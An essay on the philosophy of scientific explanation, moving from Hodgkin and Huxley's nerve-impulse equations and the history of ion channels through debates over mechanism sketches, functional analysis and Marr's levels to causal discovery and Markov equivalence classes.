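Here *V* is the membrane's voltage relative to its resting value, and the four terms are currents that flow in parallel.

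| Term | Current |
|---|---|
| *C* d*V*/d*t* | charge building up on the membrane, which can store an amount *C* per unit of voltage |
| *G*ₖ*n*⁴(*V* − *V*ₖ) | potassium ions |
| *G*ₙₐ*m*³*h*(*V* − *V*ₙₐ) | sodium ions |
| *G*ₗ(*V* − *V*ₗ) | a small leak of chloride and other ions |

In each of the last three terms, the bracket measures how strongly the ions tend to cross. It is zero at the voltage where that kind of ion has no net tendency to move either way. The rest of the term is the conductance, which measures how easily the ions can cross. *G*ₖ and *G*ₙₐ are the largest possible conductances, and *n*, *m* and *h* are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much of that maximum is available. They change with time according to equations of the form

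d*n*/d*t* = *α*(1 − *n*) − *βn*,

where the rates *α* and *β* depend only on the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to match the shape of the measured curves. After a step in voltage, the potassium conductance rises slowly at first, but when the voltage returns to normal it begins to fall at once. Raising *n* to the fourth power reproduces this. When *n* reaches 0.1, *n*⁴ is only 0.0001, whereas a drop in *n* from 1 to 0.9 cuts *n*⁴ by about a third. They noted that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better, but did not think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

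Hodgkin and Huxley chose all the constants to fit the voltage-clamp records, then calculated what the fibre would do when its voltage was free to change. In the calculation, a small rise in voltage increases *m*, so sodium flows in and the voltage rises further. Then *h* falls, which shuts off the sodium, and *n* rises, which lets potassium out and brings the voltage back down. To find the speed of the impulse, they guessed a value and worked through the calculation by hand. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards infinity, and they tried other values until it returned to rest. The calculated speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed in that fibre was 21.2.

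The equations also gave roughly the right threshold for an impulse, about 6 millivolts against a measured 8. They reproduced an odd effect in which a fibre fires when someone switches off a current that had been making its inside more negative. One of the few clear failures was that they overestimated the exchange of potassium.

### What Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had explained

After reporting this success, Hodgkin and Huxley cautioned that their equations were only "an empirical description of the time-course of the changes in permeability". They thought very different equations could probably have fitted the voltage-clamp data and predicted the impulse equally well.

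Hodgkin and Huxley tentatively suggested that potassium can cross the membrane only where four charged particles have all moved into position. If *n* is the chance that any one of them is in position, *n*⁴ is the chance that all four are. Sodium would need three such particles in place and no fourth particle blocking the way, which gives *m*³*h*. But they insisted that the equations' success was not evidence for this mechanism, which on Craver's scale was only a how-possibly model.

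Their caution may come partly from the failure of their earlier idea that sodium crosses the membrane attached to a negatively charged carrier molecule. If it did, a change in voltage would first move the carriers inward, and because they are negatively charged, this would produce a large outward current before any sodium came in. The records contained no such current, so that version of the carrier idea was wrong, though other versions remained possible.

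They were more confident that whatever moved had to behave as if it carried about six charges. The sodium conductance grew by a factor of about 2.7 for every 4 millivolts, and a particle with a single charge would need about 25 millivolts to respond that much. Moving so much charge should itself produce a small current, which they could not detect. They reckoned it could hardly be more than a few per cent of the sodium current.

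### How "channel" acquired a meaning

Hodgkin and Huxley never mentioned channels in their 1952 papers. Catacuzzeno and colleagues trace the idea of membrane pores back to the 1840s, but in the 1950s "pore" and "channel" were vague words for wherever ions crossed. At a 1966 Biophysical Society meeting, two young researchers, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong, presented work with "channel" in the titles. The session chair, Toshio Narahashi, announced that nobody could use the word. When they objected, he allowed it "provided it did not imply any mechanism".

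Hille and Armstrong wanted the word "channel" to imply a mechanism. In a passage Craver quotes, Hille later recalled that their early papers assumed channels are water-filled protein pores, that sodium and potassium have different ones, and that gates open and close them. None of this followed from the fact that ions cross the membrane. Ichiji Tasaki, an eminent physiologist, thought that large molecules in the membrane switched between two stable states, and that this could explain the nerve impulse without channels.

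Two poisons provided evidence that sodium and potassium ions take separate pathways. Tetrodotoxin, from pufferfish, stops the sodium current without affecting the potassium current, and the compound TEA does the reverse. Hille then tested which other ions could get through the sodium pathway. He estimated that its narrowest part was about 3 by 5 ångströms, but size alone did not determine which ions passed. Hydroxyguanidinium got through, but the smaller methylammonium did not, and neither did any other ion he tested that had a methyl group. Hille suggested that oxygen atoms lining the pore form hydrogen bonds with the ions that pass.

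Armstrong attached a long greasy tail to TEA and put the modified drug inside the fibre. The potassium current started normally and then died away, as though the drug could enter a pore only after a gate had opened. Adding potassium outside the fibre cleared the block faster, which makes sense if incoming ions push the drug back out. He also found that enzymes that cut up proteins stopped the sodium current from shutting off. This suggested that a piece of protein on a flexible chain normally swings in and plugs the pore.

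In 1973 two groups detected the small current, about 2% of the peak sodium current, that Hodgkin and Huxley had looked for without finding it. Yet in the same year Armstrong and his colleagues admitted that there was "surprisingly little evidence" that channels were made of protein.

In 1976, Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann made a recording that many researchers had been waiting for, of the current through a single channel, by pressing a fine glass pipette against a frog's muscle fibre. Catacuzzeno and Franciolini (2025), in *Celebrating 50 Years of Single-Channel Recording with the Patch Clamp*, report that the current jumped between "off" and "on" in steps of a few picoamperes. One picoampere is about six million ions per second, which makes sense if a pore opens and ions pour through. These channels respond to the chemical acetylcholine, so the recordings did not directly show how sodium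 crosses a nerve membrane. But other researchers soon purified a sodium channel from electric eels, and in 1984 Shosaku Numa's group worked out its sequence of more than 1,800 amino acids. The sequence contains four similar stretches with regularly spaced positive charges, which form helices that move when the voltage changes.

Craver uses this history to show how to tell real parts from useful fictions. Real parts have a stable set of properties, independent methods can detect them, and experimenters can use them to change other things. By the 1980s channels met all these conditions, but the "particles" in Hodgkin and Huxley's picture never did. Craver concedes that parts of their equations turned out to correspond to features of the channels, but he calls this fortuitous. That seems right for the power of four. The potassium channel does have four voltage sensors, but Hodgkin and Huxley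 could just as well have chosen five or six. They inferred the large moving charge, however, from how steeply the conductance changed with voltage, so getting that right was not luck.

### Did the equations already explain the impulse?

Craver argues that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations do not by themselves explain the action potential. Although they name real currents and show what depends on what, he points out that a mathematical dependence need not be causal, so someone has to add which variables are the causes. For example, a flagpole's height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, even though the shadow does not cause the height.

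Hodgkin and Huxley had good evidence that voltage controls the conductances. The voltage clamp is an intervention, since the experimenter sets the voltage and sees how the conductances respond. They also checked whether the current might be controlling the conductance instead. With little sodium outside the fibre, the sodium current flowed outward instead of inward, but at a given voltage it still rose and fell over the same time course. So Craver's reply works against the equations alone, but not against the equations as Hodgkin and Huxley used them.

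In the paragraph after their warning, Hodgkin and Huxley say that simple changes in permeability, of the kind they had measured, are "a sufficient explanation" of the impulse and the other phenomena that their equations fitted. This is consistent with the warning, because they thought they had explained the impulse but not why permeability changes with voltage. Craver accepts something close to this when he says that their background knowledge of ions and membranes gave a partial explanation, or sketch, of the impulse.

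Levy (2014), in *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, thinks that even the word "sketch" understates what the model achieves. On his view, the model deliberately leaves out molecular detail to explain the whole cell's behaviour as the product of many small events. This is plausible, since by one later estimate squid nerve has 330 sodium channels per square micrometre, or about 33 billion per square centimetre. With so many, it hardly matters to the total current which ones are open at a given moment. However, the number of channels does not help explain why any of them responds to voltage, so Levy's point is much stronger for the impulse than for the permeability changes.

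### Frames and difference-makers

In a 2021 book on black boxes, the philosopher Marco Nathan treats them in general as placeholders. The chapter *Placeholders* begins with a puzzle about biological fitness, which he defines as the propensity of an organism or trait to survive and reproduce. Biologists use fitness in explanations, which seems legitimate because it is a placeholder for a deeper account. But fitness is also a disposition, and Nathan thinks a disposition can describe the behaviour associated with it but not explain it.

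His solution is to distinguish two jobs that a placeholder can do. A *frame* stands in for a range of behaviours to be explained. A *difference-maker* stands in for the mechanisms that produce those behaviours, so it can be part of an explanation.

Dark peppered moths became common in the sooty parts of England in the nineteenth century. As a frame, "dark moths were fitter there" summarizes the fact to be explained, that they tended to survive and reproduce more successfully than pale ones. As a difference-maker, "fitness" stands for whatever gave them this advantage. In the 1950s Bernard Kettlewell released marked moths in a polluted wood near Birmingham and recaptured about twice as large a share of the dark ones as of the pale ones. In an unpolluted wood in Dorset, the pale ones did better. The usual explanation is that birds overlook moths that match the bark.

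Frames are useful even though they don't explain. *Triangulating my interpretation of methods*, a LessWrong review of Nathan's book, describes how a rough frame lets scientists start an inquiry before they have a detailed model of their subject. Narahashi's condition in effect limited "channel" to this use, so that the word meant only "however the ions cross".

The difference-maker is harder to defend. Molière's candidate could claim that "dormitive virtue" stands in for whatever in opium causes sleep, which would seem to make it a difference-maker too. Nathan distinguishes placeholders by what people use them to do, but showing that a placeholder stands for something in particular takes separate evidence, such as Kettlewell's moth experiments.

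### Boxes inside boxes

An explanation still contains placeholders after a mechanism is found. Haskel-Ittah (2023), in *Explanatory black boxes and mechanistic reasoning*, argues that missing pieces are an inherent part of mechanistic explanations and that science students need to learn to recognise them. Livni Alcasid and Haskel-Ittah (2026), in *Black-Box Pedagogy Supports Mechanistic Reasoning & Epistemic Cognition*, define an explanatory black box as a causal statement that hides an underlying mechanism, such as "smoking causes cancer". Opening this box reveals that benzo[a]pyrene in cigarette smoke damages DNA, which is another causal statement that hides a mechanism. Enzymes in the body turn benzo[a]pyrene into a compound that binds to DNA, but how the enzymes do that still needs explaining.

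The same researchers tried teaching this way. *Supporting Students' Mechanistic Reasoning Through Black-Box Pedagogy* reports that students who had mostly described a correlation between a harmful agent and cancer later mentioned DNA damage and abnormal proteins. The unit also taught the underlying mechanisms, so comparing answers before and after cannot show how much of the improvement came from talking about black boxes. It is more telling that, as the unit went on, the students asked more questions aimed at opening the boxes they had identified. Some students who made posters about diseases could also give reasons for leaving certain boxes closed.

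Some placeholder labels are more useful than others, even before anyone finds the mechanism. Craver's first condition, that people acknowledge the gap, only makes a placeholder harmless. Under Narahashi's rule, everyone acknowledged that "channel" implied no mechanism, but nobody could have used the word to decide what experiment to do next. Hille and Armstrong took the greater risk of using "channel" to mean a pore, which gave researchers predictions they could test. If channels were pores, they should have a size, and if sodium and potassium had different channels, a poison might block one and spare the other.

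*History of Science, Black-Boxing Style*, a chapter of Nathan's book, calls Gregor Mendel the rightful founder of genetics even though he had virtually no understanding of what genes are. But he was definite about what his hereditary factors do. Each pea plant has two factors for a trait and passes on one of them. When he crossed round-seeded with wrinkled-seeded peas and let the offspring fertilise themselves, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, close to three to one. If he was right, a third of the round seeds should have two "round" factors and grow into plants that produce only round seeds. Of the 565 he tested, 193 did, or about 34%.

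In the early twentieth century, by contrast, many psychologists explained fighting by an instinct of pugnacity and curiosity by an instinct of curiosity. The sociologist Luther Bernard surveyed this literature in 1924 and found that writers had proposed thousands of instincts. Some writers made further claims, for instance that an instinct was inherited. But anyone who came across a new kind of behaviour could propose another instinct to explain it, and none of the existing instincts would have given a reason to object.

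## Whether a functional explanation is complete without the mechanism

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation like Mendel's, which leaves out what hereditary factors are made of, can be complete or is only an unfinished description of the mechanism. They have argued mainly about psychology, because psychologists often explain how people remember or recognise things by dividing the task into simpler ones, without mentioning neurons.

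Many philosophers followed Fodor and Cummins in treating functional analysis as a separate kind of explanation that psychologists can complete without help from neuroscience. In 2011 Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is instead a mechanism sketch.

### The mechanism sketch argument

*Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, a blog post announcing a paper, describes functional analyses as "elliptical" mechanistic explanations, meaning that they leave something out.

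1. Functional analyses and mechanistic explanations both explain a system's capacity by organised activities inside the system.
2. Something has to carry out each activity, and what a thing can do depends on how it is built. Functional and structural descriptions therefore constrain each other.
3. A functional analysis explains a capacity only if it describes sub-capacities that the system really uses, because there are many arbitrary ways to divide a capacity up.
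4. The sub-capacities that a system really uses are activities of its components.
5. So any functional analysis that explains something partly describes a mechanism. Filling in the missing structure turns it into a full mechanistic explanation.

If this is right, psychology is not explanatorily independent of neuroscience, because both describe the same mechanisms.

A pocket calculator illustrates the second step. Suppose an analysis of the calculator includes a part that stores any number of up to eight digits. If an engineer opens the calculator and finds that this part consists of ten two-way switches, the analysis must be wrong, because ten switches have only 1,024 settings. The calculator's behavior can also rule out a mechanism. If it keeps a number stored for a year without a battery, the part cannot be a circuit that loses its charge within seconds.

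Barberis (2013), in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, points out that Piccinini and Craver make several claims, some of which could be true without the others. One is that functional analysis is a kind of mechanistic explanation. Another is that a functional analysis is only a sketch and is unsatisfactory until someone adds the structure. Piccinini and Craver allow psychologists to choose their own phenomena, experiments and concepts, so their conclusion is about what completes an explanation and doesn't require psychologists to become neuroscientists.

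*Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver defend a claim about what functional analyses *are* with reasons about what they *should* be. This objection to the third step is fair. An analysis that divides a capacity arbitrarily may be bad, but that does not show that people who propose functional analyses are trying to describe mechanisms.

The fourth step is also open to doubt, because a cook's capacities to stir and pour belong to the whole cook. Weiskopf adds in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* that psychologists can check such an analysis without looking for parts. If someone explains a child's long division by the abilities to multiply, subtract and copy numbers, a teacher can test each ability separately. But a child could have all these abilities and still divide in some other way, so the teacher would also need evidence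 that the child uses them when dividing.

### What a model has to match

In the same year, Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, proposed a test for explanatory models, which they called the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. It says that in a successful explanatory model in cognitive or systems neuroscience:

- (a) the model's variables correspond to components, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism that produces, maintains or underlies the phenomenon; and
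- (b) the dependencies that the model asserts between these variables, which may be mathematical, correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's components.

One of their test cases is a model of finger movements. People can wag both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers, but if they keep speeding up, their fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. In 1985 Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz described this with the equation

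d*φ*/d*t* = −*a* sin *φ* − 2*b* sin 2*φ*,

where *φ* is how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0° for mirror-image movement and 180° for parallel movement. Near 180°, a small deviation grows at the rate *a* − 4*b*. While *b* is more than a quarter of *a*, this rate is negative, so the deviation dies away and the fingers stay parallel. The ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up. Once it drops below a quarter, any small wobble grows until the fingers reach the mirror-image pattern, which is stable at every speed.

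The equation describes the switch neatly, but *a* and *b* do not stand for anything in the nerves or muscles. Kaplan and Craver therefore classify it as a description of the phenomenon. By Woodward's standard, it might still help explain why someone's fingers switched when they did, since they would have stayed parallel at a lower speed. But it doesn't explain how the nervous system produces either pattern.

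An incomplete or idealised model can meet the requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that he is committed to "more details the better". Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, reports a narrower claim, that a model explains more if it identifies more of the *relevant* features of the mechanism. The parts can also be in different places. Piccinini and Craver accept that the structure behind a functional component may be too spread out for anyone to locate it neatly in the brain.

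### A model with impossible parts

Weiskopf's main counterexample is a 1992 model of object recognition by John Hummel and Irving Biederman, known as JIM ("John and Irv's Model"). It assumes people recognise objects by breaking them into simple three-dimensional shapes called geons, such as blocks, cones and cylinders. A mug, for example, is a cylinder with a curved tube on its side, while a bucket has the tube on top.

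JIM has seven layers. The first represents the edges in a line drawing. The second finds corners, axes of symmetry and filled regions, and the third uses these to work out each geon's attributes, such as its size and whether its axis is straight or curved. The fourth and fifth represent relations, such as one geon being above another. The sixth combines each geon with its relations, and the seventh identifies the object. Like people, JIM recognizes objects well when they change size or appear in mirror image, but less well when the picture is rotated.

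The network must also keep track of which attributes belong together, or it might give the mug a curved body and a straight handle. It does this by making the cells for the same geon fire at the same instant. Connections called Fast Enabling Links synchronize the cells, and Hummel and Biederman let signals travel along these links at infinite speed. They admitted this assumption was "clearly incorrect" but expected later versions of the model to need such links too.

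Weiskopf thinks that JIM can explain object recognition even though its links correspond to no part of the brain. Similarly, he thinks JIM could be right even if the brain has no separate maps for corners, axes and filled regions, as long as some stable pattern of brain activity performs the function of each layer.

The links are a weaker example than the layers. Weiskopf himself says that something in the brain does what the links do, since distant groups of neurons sometimes fire in synchrony. A mechanist can say that the synchrony is the part of the model that explains, and treat the infinite speed as a convenient falsehood. If neurons never synchronised, JIM would be wrong about how people keep the attributes of different geons apart, even if it matched their performance well.

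His discussion of attention is more persuasive. In ALCOVE, a model of categorisation, people classify a new thing by comparing it with remembered examples, and an "attentional gate" determines how much each kind of difference matters. Suppose an unfamiliar animal differs from a remembered cat by one unit of size, and from a remembered dog by one unit of shape. In a simplified version of the model, the similarity to each is *e*^(−*d*), where *d* is the weighted difference, and the probability of answering "cat" is the cat's share of the total similarity. If size and shape both have a weight of 1, the two similarities are equal and the probability is 50%. If attention shifts to give shape a weight of 1.5 and size 0.5, the similarity is 0.61 to the cat and 0.22 to the dog, and the probability of "cat" rises to 73%.

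Psychologists can test for an attentional gate without finding it at one place in the brain. They can shift people's attention with rewards or distractions and see the effects on classifications, similarity judgements and mistakes. Weiskopf argues that attentional gates therefore meet the same conditions for being real parts that Craver applies to ion channels.

Mechanists can reply that Weiskopf has found a real part that happens to be spread out. He thinks this reply makes the idea of a mechanism too thin, because if a part can be any widely distributed process, it is hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins. But *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology*, a blog post that also defends psychology's independence, suggests a way to draw boundaries without relying on location, which mechanists could use too. It uses Herbert Simon's idea that the parts of a social system, such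 as a family or a bank, belong together because they interact strongly, wherever they are.

In *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, Weiskopf calls cognitive models "physically noncommittal", although he accepts that they and the system's physical structure constrain one another. Piccinini and Craver similarly say that functional and structural descriptions constrain one another.

### Evidence from behaviour alone

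The philosopher David Barrett raises a different objection to the third step of the argument. He accepts that psychologists must distinguish the analysis a system really uses from one it merely could use, but he thinks they can often do this without any facts about neurons. The side effects of a method can reveal that a system uses it, as with Cummins's multiplying machines.

One of Barrett's examples is working memory, which holds information for a few seconds while people use it. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory, and one of its parts, later called the phonological loop, stores words as sounds and refreshes them by silent speech. People find letters that sound alike, such as B, D, P and T, harder to remember in order than letters that sound different. This difference largely disappears if they repeat an irrelevant word, such as "the", aloud while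 reading the list. The model's explanation is that written letters have to enter the store by silent speech, which repeating the word prevents. If people hear the letters instead, the difference remains, because spoken letters enter the store directly.

This seems to be good evidence for the loop. Mechanists can answer that an analysis can be true without being complete. The model leaves out how the brain keeps a sound available for a second or two, so a psychologist who wants to know that will have to look further. Barrett's point still holds for the original question of why talking removes the effect of similar sounds, because it is hard to see what naming the neurons would add to that answer.

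A reader who commented on *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* made a similar point about Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on puzzles such as DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. Their account predicted about 90% of how people tackled the puzzles, and the reader thought this would be a striking coincidence if the account explained nothing. Accurate prediction is weaker evidence than Barrett's, since Balmer's formula was even more accurate. The loop has more in its favour because it explains what happens when experimenters interfere with one of its supposed parts.

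### How far the argument reaches

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, defends a much narrower version of Piccinini and Craver's argument. She concedes that the argument fails for explanations of general types of behaviour, because the same pattern of activities may be stable across people or species whose physical parts differ. She also concedes that it fails for *contrastive* explanations, which explain why one thing happened rather than another.

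Her example of a contrastive explanation comes from Saul Sternberg's memory experiments in the 1960s. Participants saw a short list of digits, then a test digit, and pulled one of two levers to say whether it had been on the list. Each extra digit slowed "yes" and "no" answers roughly equally, by about 38 milliseconds. If participants had stopped searching when they found a match, a list of six would have needed six comparisons for "no" but only three and a half on average for "yes". The "yes" answers would then have gained about 95 milliseconds over the "no" answers, and more on longer lists. They did not gain this advantage, so Sternberg concluded that people search the whole list even after finding a match.

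The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used this case against Piccinini and Craver, and Rumana agrees that the explanation needs no facts about what carries out the search. She thinks Piccinini and Craver's argument works only for complete explanations of single events, such as an account of everything that made a difference to one participant's pull of the lever. That account would have to include the neurons as well as what they did. Rumana concedes a lot here, because psychologists rarely want to know everything about a single pull.

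Rumana then suggests a way to resist even the narrow version. A participant's answer is correct because of the printed digits and Sternberg's instructions, which are not part of the mechanism in the participant's head. To explain how people answer correctly, a functional analysis has to show how the steps in their heads match the structure of the task. For instance, the digits stand for numbers, and the participant represents those numbers. On this view, a description of the mechanism alone would leave out something the functional analysis includes.

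She does not claim to have proved that tasks are independent of mechanisms in this way. A mechanist might define the task by what the participant's brain evolved or learned to do, though that seems a strange way to explain why a particular lever was the right one. A better reply is to count correctness as part of what needs explaining. The rules of arithmetic help to explain why a calculator's answers are right, but an engineer can still explain mechanistically how it produces them.

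### How much detail to include

People have built calculators from gears, relays and transistors. Philosophers use the term *multiple realisation* for the fact that different physical structures can have the same function. Some think this favours functional explanations, because an account of a mechanical calculator's gears would leave out what it has in common with the other kinds.

Barberis borrows an example about eyes from Weiskopf. Horseshoe crabs have compound eyes with a fairly simple network of connections, while vertebrate retinas have several layers and many more cell types. In both, activity in one receptor can reduce the response to light at neighbouring points. This effect, called *lateral inhibition*, exaggerates edges. Suppose, as a simplification, that each point's output is the light it receives minus a tenth of the light at each of its two neighbours.

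| Point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Output | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 | 16 | 16 |

The light stays the same beyond both ends of the row. Point 3 has one bright neighbour, so its output is lower than that of the other dark points, and point 4 has one dark neighbour, so its output is higher than that of the other bright points. This may be why people see a thin dark band and a thin bright band, called Mach bands, where the brightness of a surface changes. The explanation is the same for any eye with this pattern, whatever its cells are like.

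Barberis argues that modellers have to choose between precision and this kind of generality, because making a description more precise can only reduce the number of possible systems it fits. "Neighbours reduce each other's output" fits every possible eye that "neighbours reduce each other's output by exactly a tenth" fits, and others as well. He uses this trade-off to pose a dilemma for Piccinini and Craver. If mechanists value generality, a functional analysis may be a good explanation despite its lack of detail, so they should not call it unsatisfactory. If they do not, their aims differ from those of people who give functional analyses, and functional analysis isn't a kind of mechanistic explanation.

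Mechanists can accept the first option without giving up much. Craver himself says that abstract diagrams of the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory, show regularities that are invisible in more precise ones. Boone and Piccinini hold in *Mechanistic Abstraction* that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation usually leaves out many details. But mechanists who accept this option can no longer call a functional analysis unsatisfactory just because it is abstract.

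Arnon Levy and William Bechtel go further and treat abstract organisation itself as mechanistic. They discuss *network motifs*, small patterns of connection that recur in many biological networks. In one pattern, gene A switches on gene B, and gene C needs both A and B to switch on. If a signal activates A only briefly, too little of B's product builds up and C stays off. If the signal lasts, C switches on after a delay. The pattern therefore filters out brief signals, and we can work this out from the connections without knowing the chemistry. Levy and Bechtel count this as a mechanistic explanation because it shows how the organisation of the parts produces the behaviour.

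Darren Bradley thinks more information always improves an explanation, and that omitting a detail helps only when it makes a claim more informative. "If the balloon gets hotter than 49 °C, it pops" is more informative than "If a hair dryer makes the balloon hotter than 49 °C, it pops", because it also covers a balloon in a hot car. But replacing "it pops" with "something happens to it" makes the claim less informative.

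Bradley argues that functional laws explain poorly because they have little content. Some mousetraps, for example, use springs, some glue and some a cage, so there may be hardly anything true of all mousetraps except that they catch mice, which we knew from the name. Not every functional generalisation has this problem. Lateral inhibition applies to very different eyes, but it also implies that there will be a dark band and a bright band at an edge, which we could not have inferred from its name.

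The remaining problem is how to decide which details are relevant. Franklin-Hall complains that mechanists have not done this even for their favourite examples. Mechanists say that a model should represent causes, divide the system into its proper parts and describe it at the right level, but she argues that their accounts of these requirements do not rule out bad explanations. Limiting the mapping requirement to relevant features does not answer her, because mechanists still have to say why an explanation of the nerve impulse should mention channels but not every atom in them.

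### Marr's computational level

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of understanding an information-processing system. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and the steps that turn one into the other. The *implementation* level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. The fact that both of Cummins's machines multiply belongs to the computational level, while whether a machine uses partial products or repeated addition belongs to the algorithmic level.

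Many mechanists think Marr's computational level only specifies what needs to be explained, while the algorithmic and implementational levels describe the mechanism. This is plausible for the part of the computational level that covers what a system computes. If we know that a cash register adds, we know what its wheels or circuits have to achieve, but not how they achieve it.

*Marr's computational level and delineating phenomena* points out that the "why" has a different job, which is to show that the computation suits the task. Marr asked why a cash register adds rather than, say, multiplies. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not affect the bill, paying in two batches should cost the same as paying all at once, and returning something should cancel its price. Addition meets these conditions, but multiplication does not, since a free item would make the whole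 bill zero.

Chirimuuta (2014), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, defends explanations of this sort in neuroscience. Some show that a computation codes information efficiently. Lateral inhibition, for example, can stop an eye from repeatedly signalling that neighbouring points are equally bright. If each point in the table subtracted 45% of the light at each neighbour instead of 10%, the outputs far from the edge would be only 1 and 2, while those at the edge would be −3.5 and 6.5, so most of the signal would be about the edge. Chirimuuta argues that such an explanation isn't mechanistic, because it does not divide the eye into parts and would apply to any mechanism that did the same computation.

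This seems to explain something, so the view that the computational level only specifies what needs explaining is too strong. But it explains why lateral inhibition is useful, and perhaps why eyes evolved to have it, not how the crab's eye produces it.

### Disagreements about the word "mechanism"

Hochstein thinks many of these disputes arise because people fail to distinguish between mechanisms in the world, models of mechanisms, and explanations that refer to mechanisms. For example, some mechanists say that the cut brake line itself explains the crash, while Bechtel replies that only people explain things, using descriptions. Both can agree that describing the tyres as the cause is wrong if the tyres were fine.

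People also disagree about what counts as a mechanism. Some philosophers would deny that a river is one, because swapping two of its water molecules makes no difference to the flow, whereas swapping a nerve cell's ion channels with its neurotransmitters would stop the cell from working. Michael Silberstein worries that if mechanists stop requiring parts that scientists can separate and locate, almost anything will count as a mechanism and the word will become trivial.

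One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to restate it without the disputed word. Levy and Bechtel call the gene loop mechanistic, and Weiskopf might call it functional, but they could still agree about what the connections explain and leave out. Their disagreement would then be mostly verbal. The same is true of the attentional gate, if everyone agrees that it is a real but widely distributed process.

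Barrett's dispute with Piccinini and Craver over the third step remains after the restatement, because it is about whether behaviour alone can show which steps a person's mind goes through. The dispute over JIM's layers also remains. If nothing in the brain, however spread out, does the job of JIM's second layer, then that layer is not part of the explanation of how people recognise a mug.

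## What causal discovery shows about the inside of a black box

Barrett and the mechanists disagree about how far behaviour alone can show which steps a person's mind goes through. Statisticians and computer scientists study a more general version of this question, and for some kinds of system they have proved what observation can and cannot settle. Their field, *causal discovery*, uses data from observing a system, intervening on it, or both to work out which variables cause which.

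The usual product is a *causal graph*, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In a graph of a heating system, for example, arrows might run to the boiler from the hall temperature and from the setting of the dial. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, distinguish the graph from a fuller description that has an equation for each variable *X*ⱼ:

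*X*ⱼ = *f*ⱼ(direct causes of *X*ⱼ, *N*ⱼ)

Here *N*ⱼ stands for random outside influences, and *f*ⱼ is the rule that turns the causes into the effect. The graph shows the direct causes but not the rule, so each arrow is itself a small black box. Someone with only the graph would know that the boiler responds to the dial, but not whether turning the dial up makes the boiler fire more or less. They could learn that from the equation, but not whether the thermostat contains a bimetal strip or a chip.

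### A relay or a common source

Suppose a sealed machine has three terminals, X, M and Y. Each is on half the time and off otherwise. X matches M 90% of the time, Y matches M 80% of the time, and mismatches at X and Y are independent of each other. One engineer labels M a relay, which passes a signal from X to Y in a chain (X → M → Y). Another labels it a common source, which drives both X and Y in a fork (X ← M → Y).

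In the chain, when X is on, M is on 90% of the time, and Y then matches it 80% of the time. In the other 10% of cases M is off, but Y is on anyway in a fifth of them. So

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

The fork gives the same answer. X and M are each on half the time, so if we see that X is on, M is 90% likely to be on, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged. The chain and the fork predict the same frequency for every combination.

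| X | M | Y | Expected cases in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 360 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 90 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 360 |

The engineers cannot find out which of them is right just by watching the system, but they might by using a battery to hold X on. In the chain, where M is a relay, M responds to X as usual, so Y is on 74% of the time. In the fork, where M is not a relay, the battery overrides M's influence on X but does not affect M. M is still on half the time, so Y is on with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

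The labels "relay" and "common source" are therefore testable. Both fit everything the engineers have observed, but either one could be true and the other false.

If Y is on only half the time, the first engineer is wrong, but the second may be wrong too. The reversed chain X ← M ← Y also fits the observations, and holding X on wouldn't affect Y in that chain either. The engineers would do better to connect the battery to M and watch X and Y.

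| Structure | Y on when X is held on | X on when M is held on | Y on when M is held on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | 74% | 50% | 80% |
| X ← M → Y | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| X ← M ← Y | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Observations alone can still provide evidence against some causal structures. If X and Y were separate causes of M with no other connection between them, they would match half the time, but they match 74% of the time. The observations also count against an extra arrow directly from X to Y, because once the engineers know the state of M, knowing the state of X doesn't help them predict Y. When M is on, for example, Y is on in 80% of cases whether X is on (360 of 450) or off (40 of 50).

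A *collider* is a variable at which two arrows meet, as they do at M in X → M ← Y. *Differentiable Structure Learning and Causal Discovery for General Binary Data* (2025) states that two graphs without loops imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. Graphs that share all their independences, and so cannot be told apart by them, form a *Markov equivalence class*. A graph is *identifiable* if the evidence and the assumptions single it out.

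How much this limits observers depends on the kind of system. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025), in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, report that for small graphs the average class has fewer than four members. But this average treats every possible graph as equally likely, and most possible graphs have many arrows. Jahn and his colleagues expect useful real-world graphs to have few. They prove that if each variable has only a few links on average, the expected class size grows exponentially with the number of variables.

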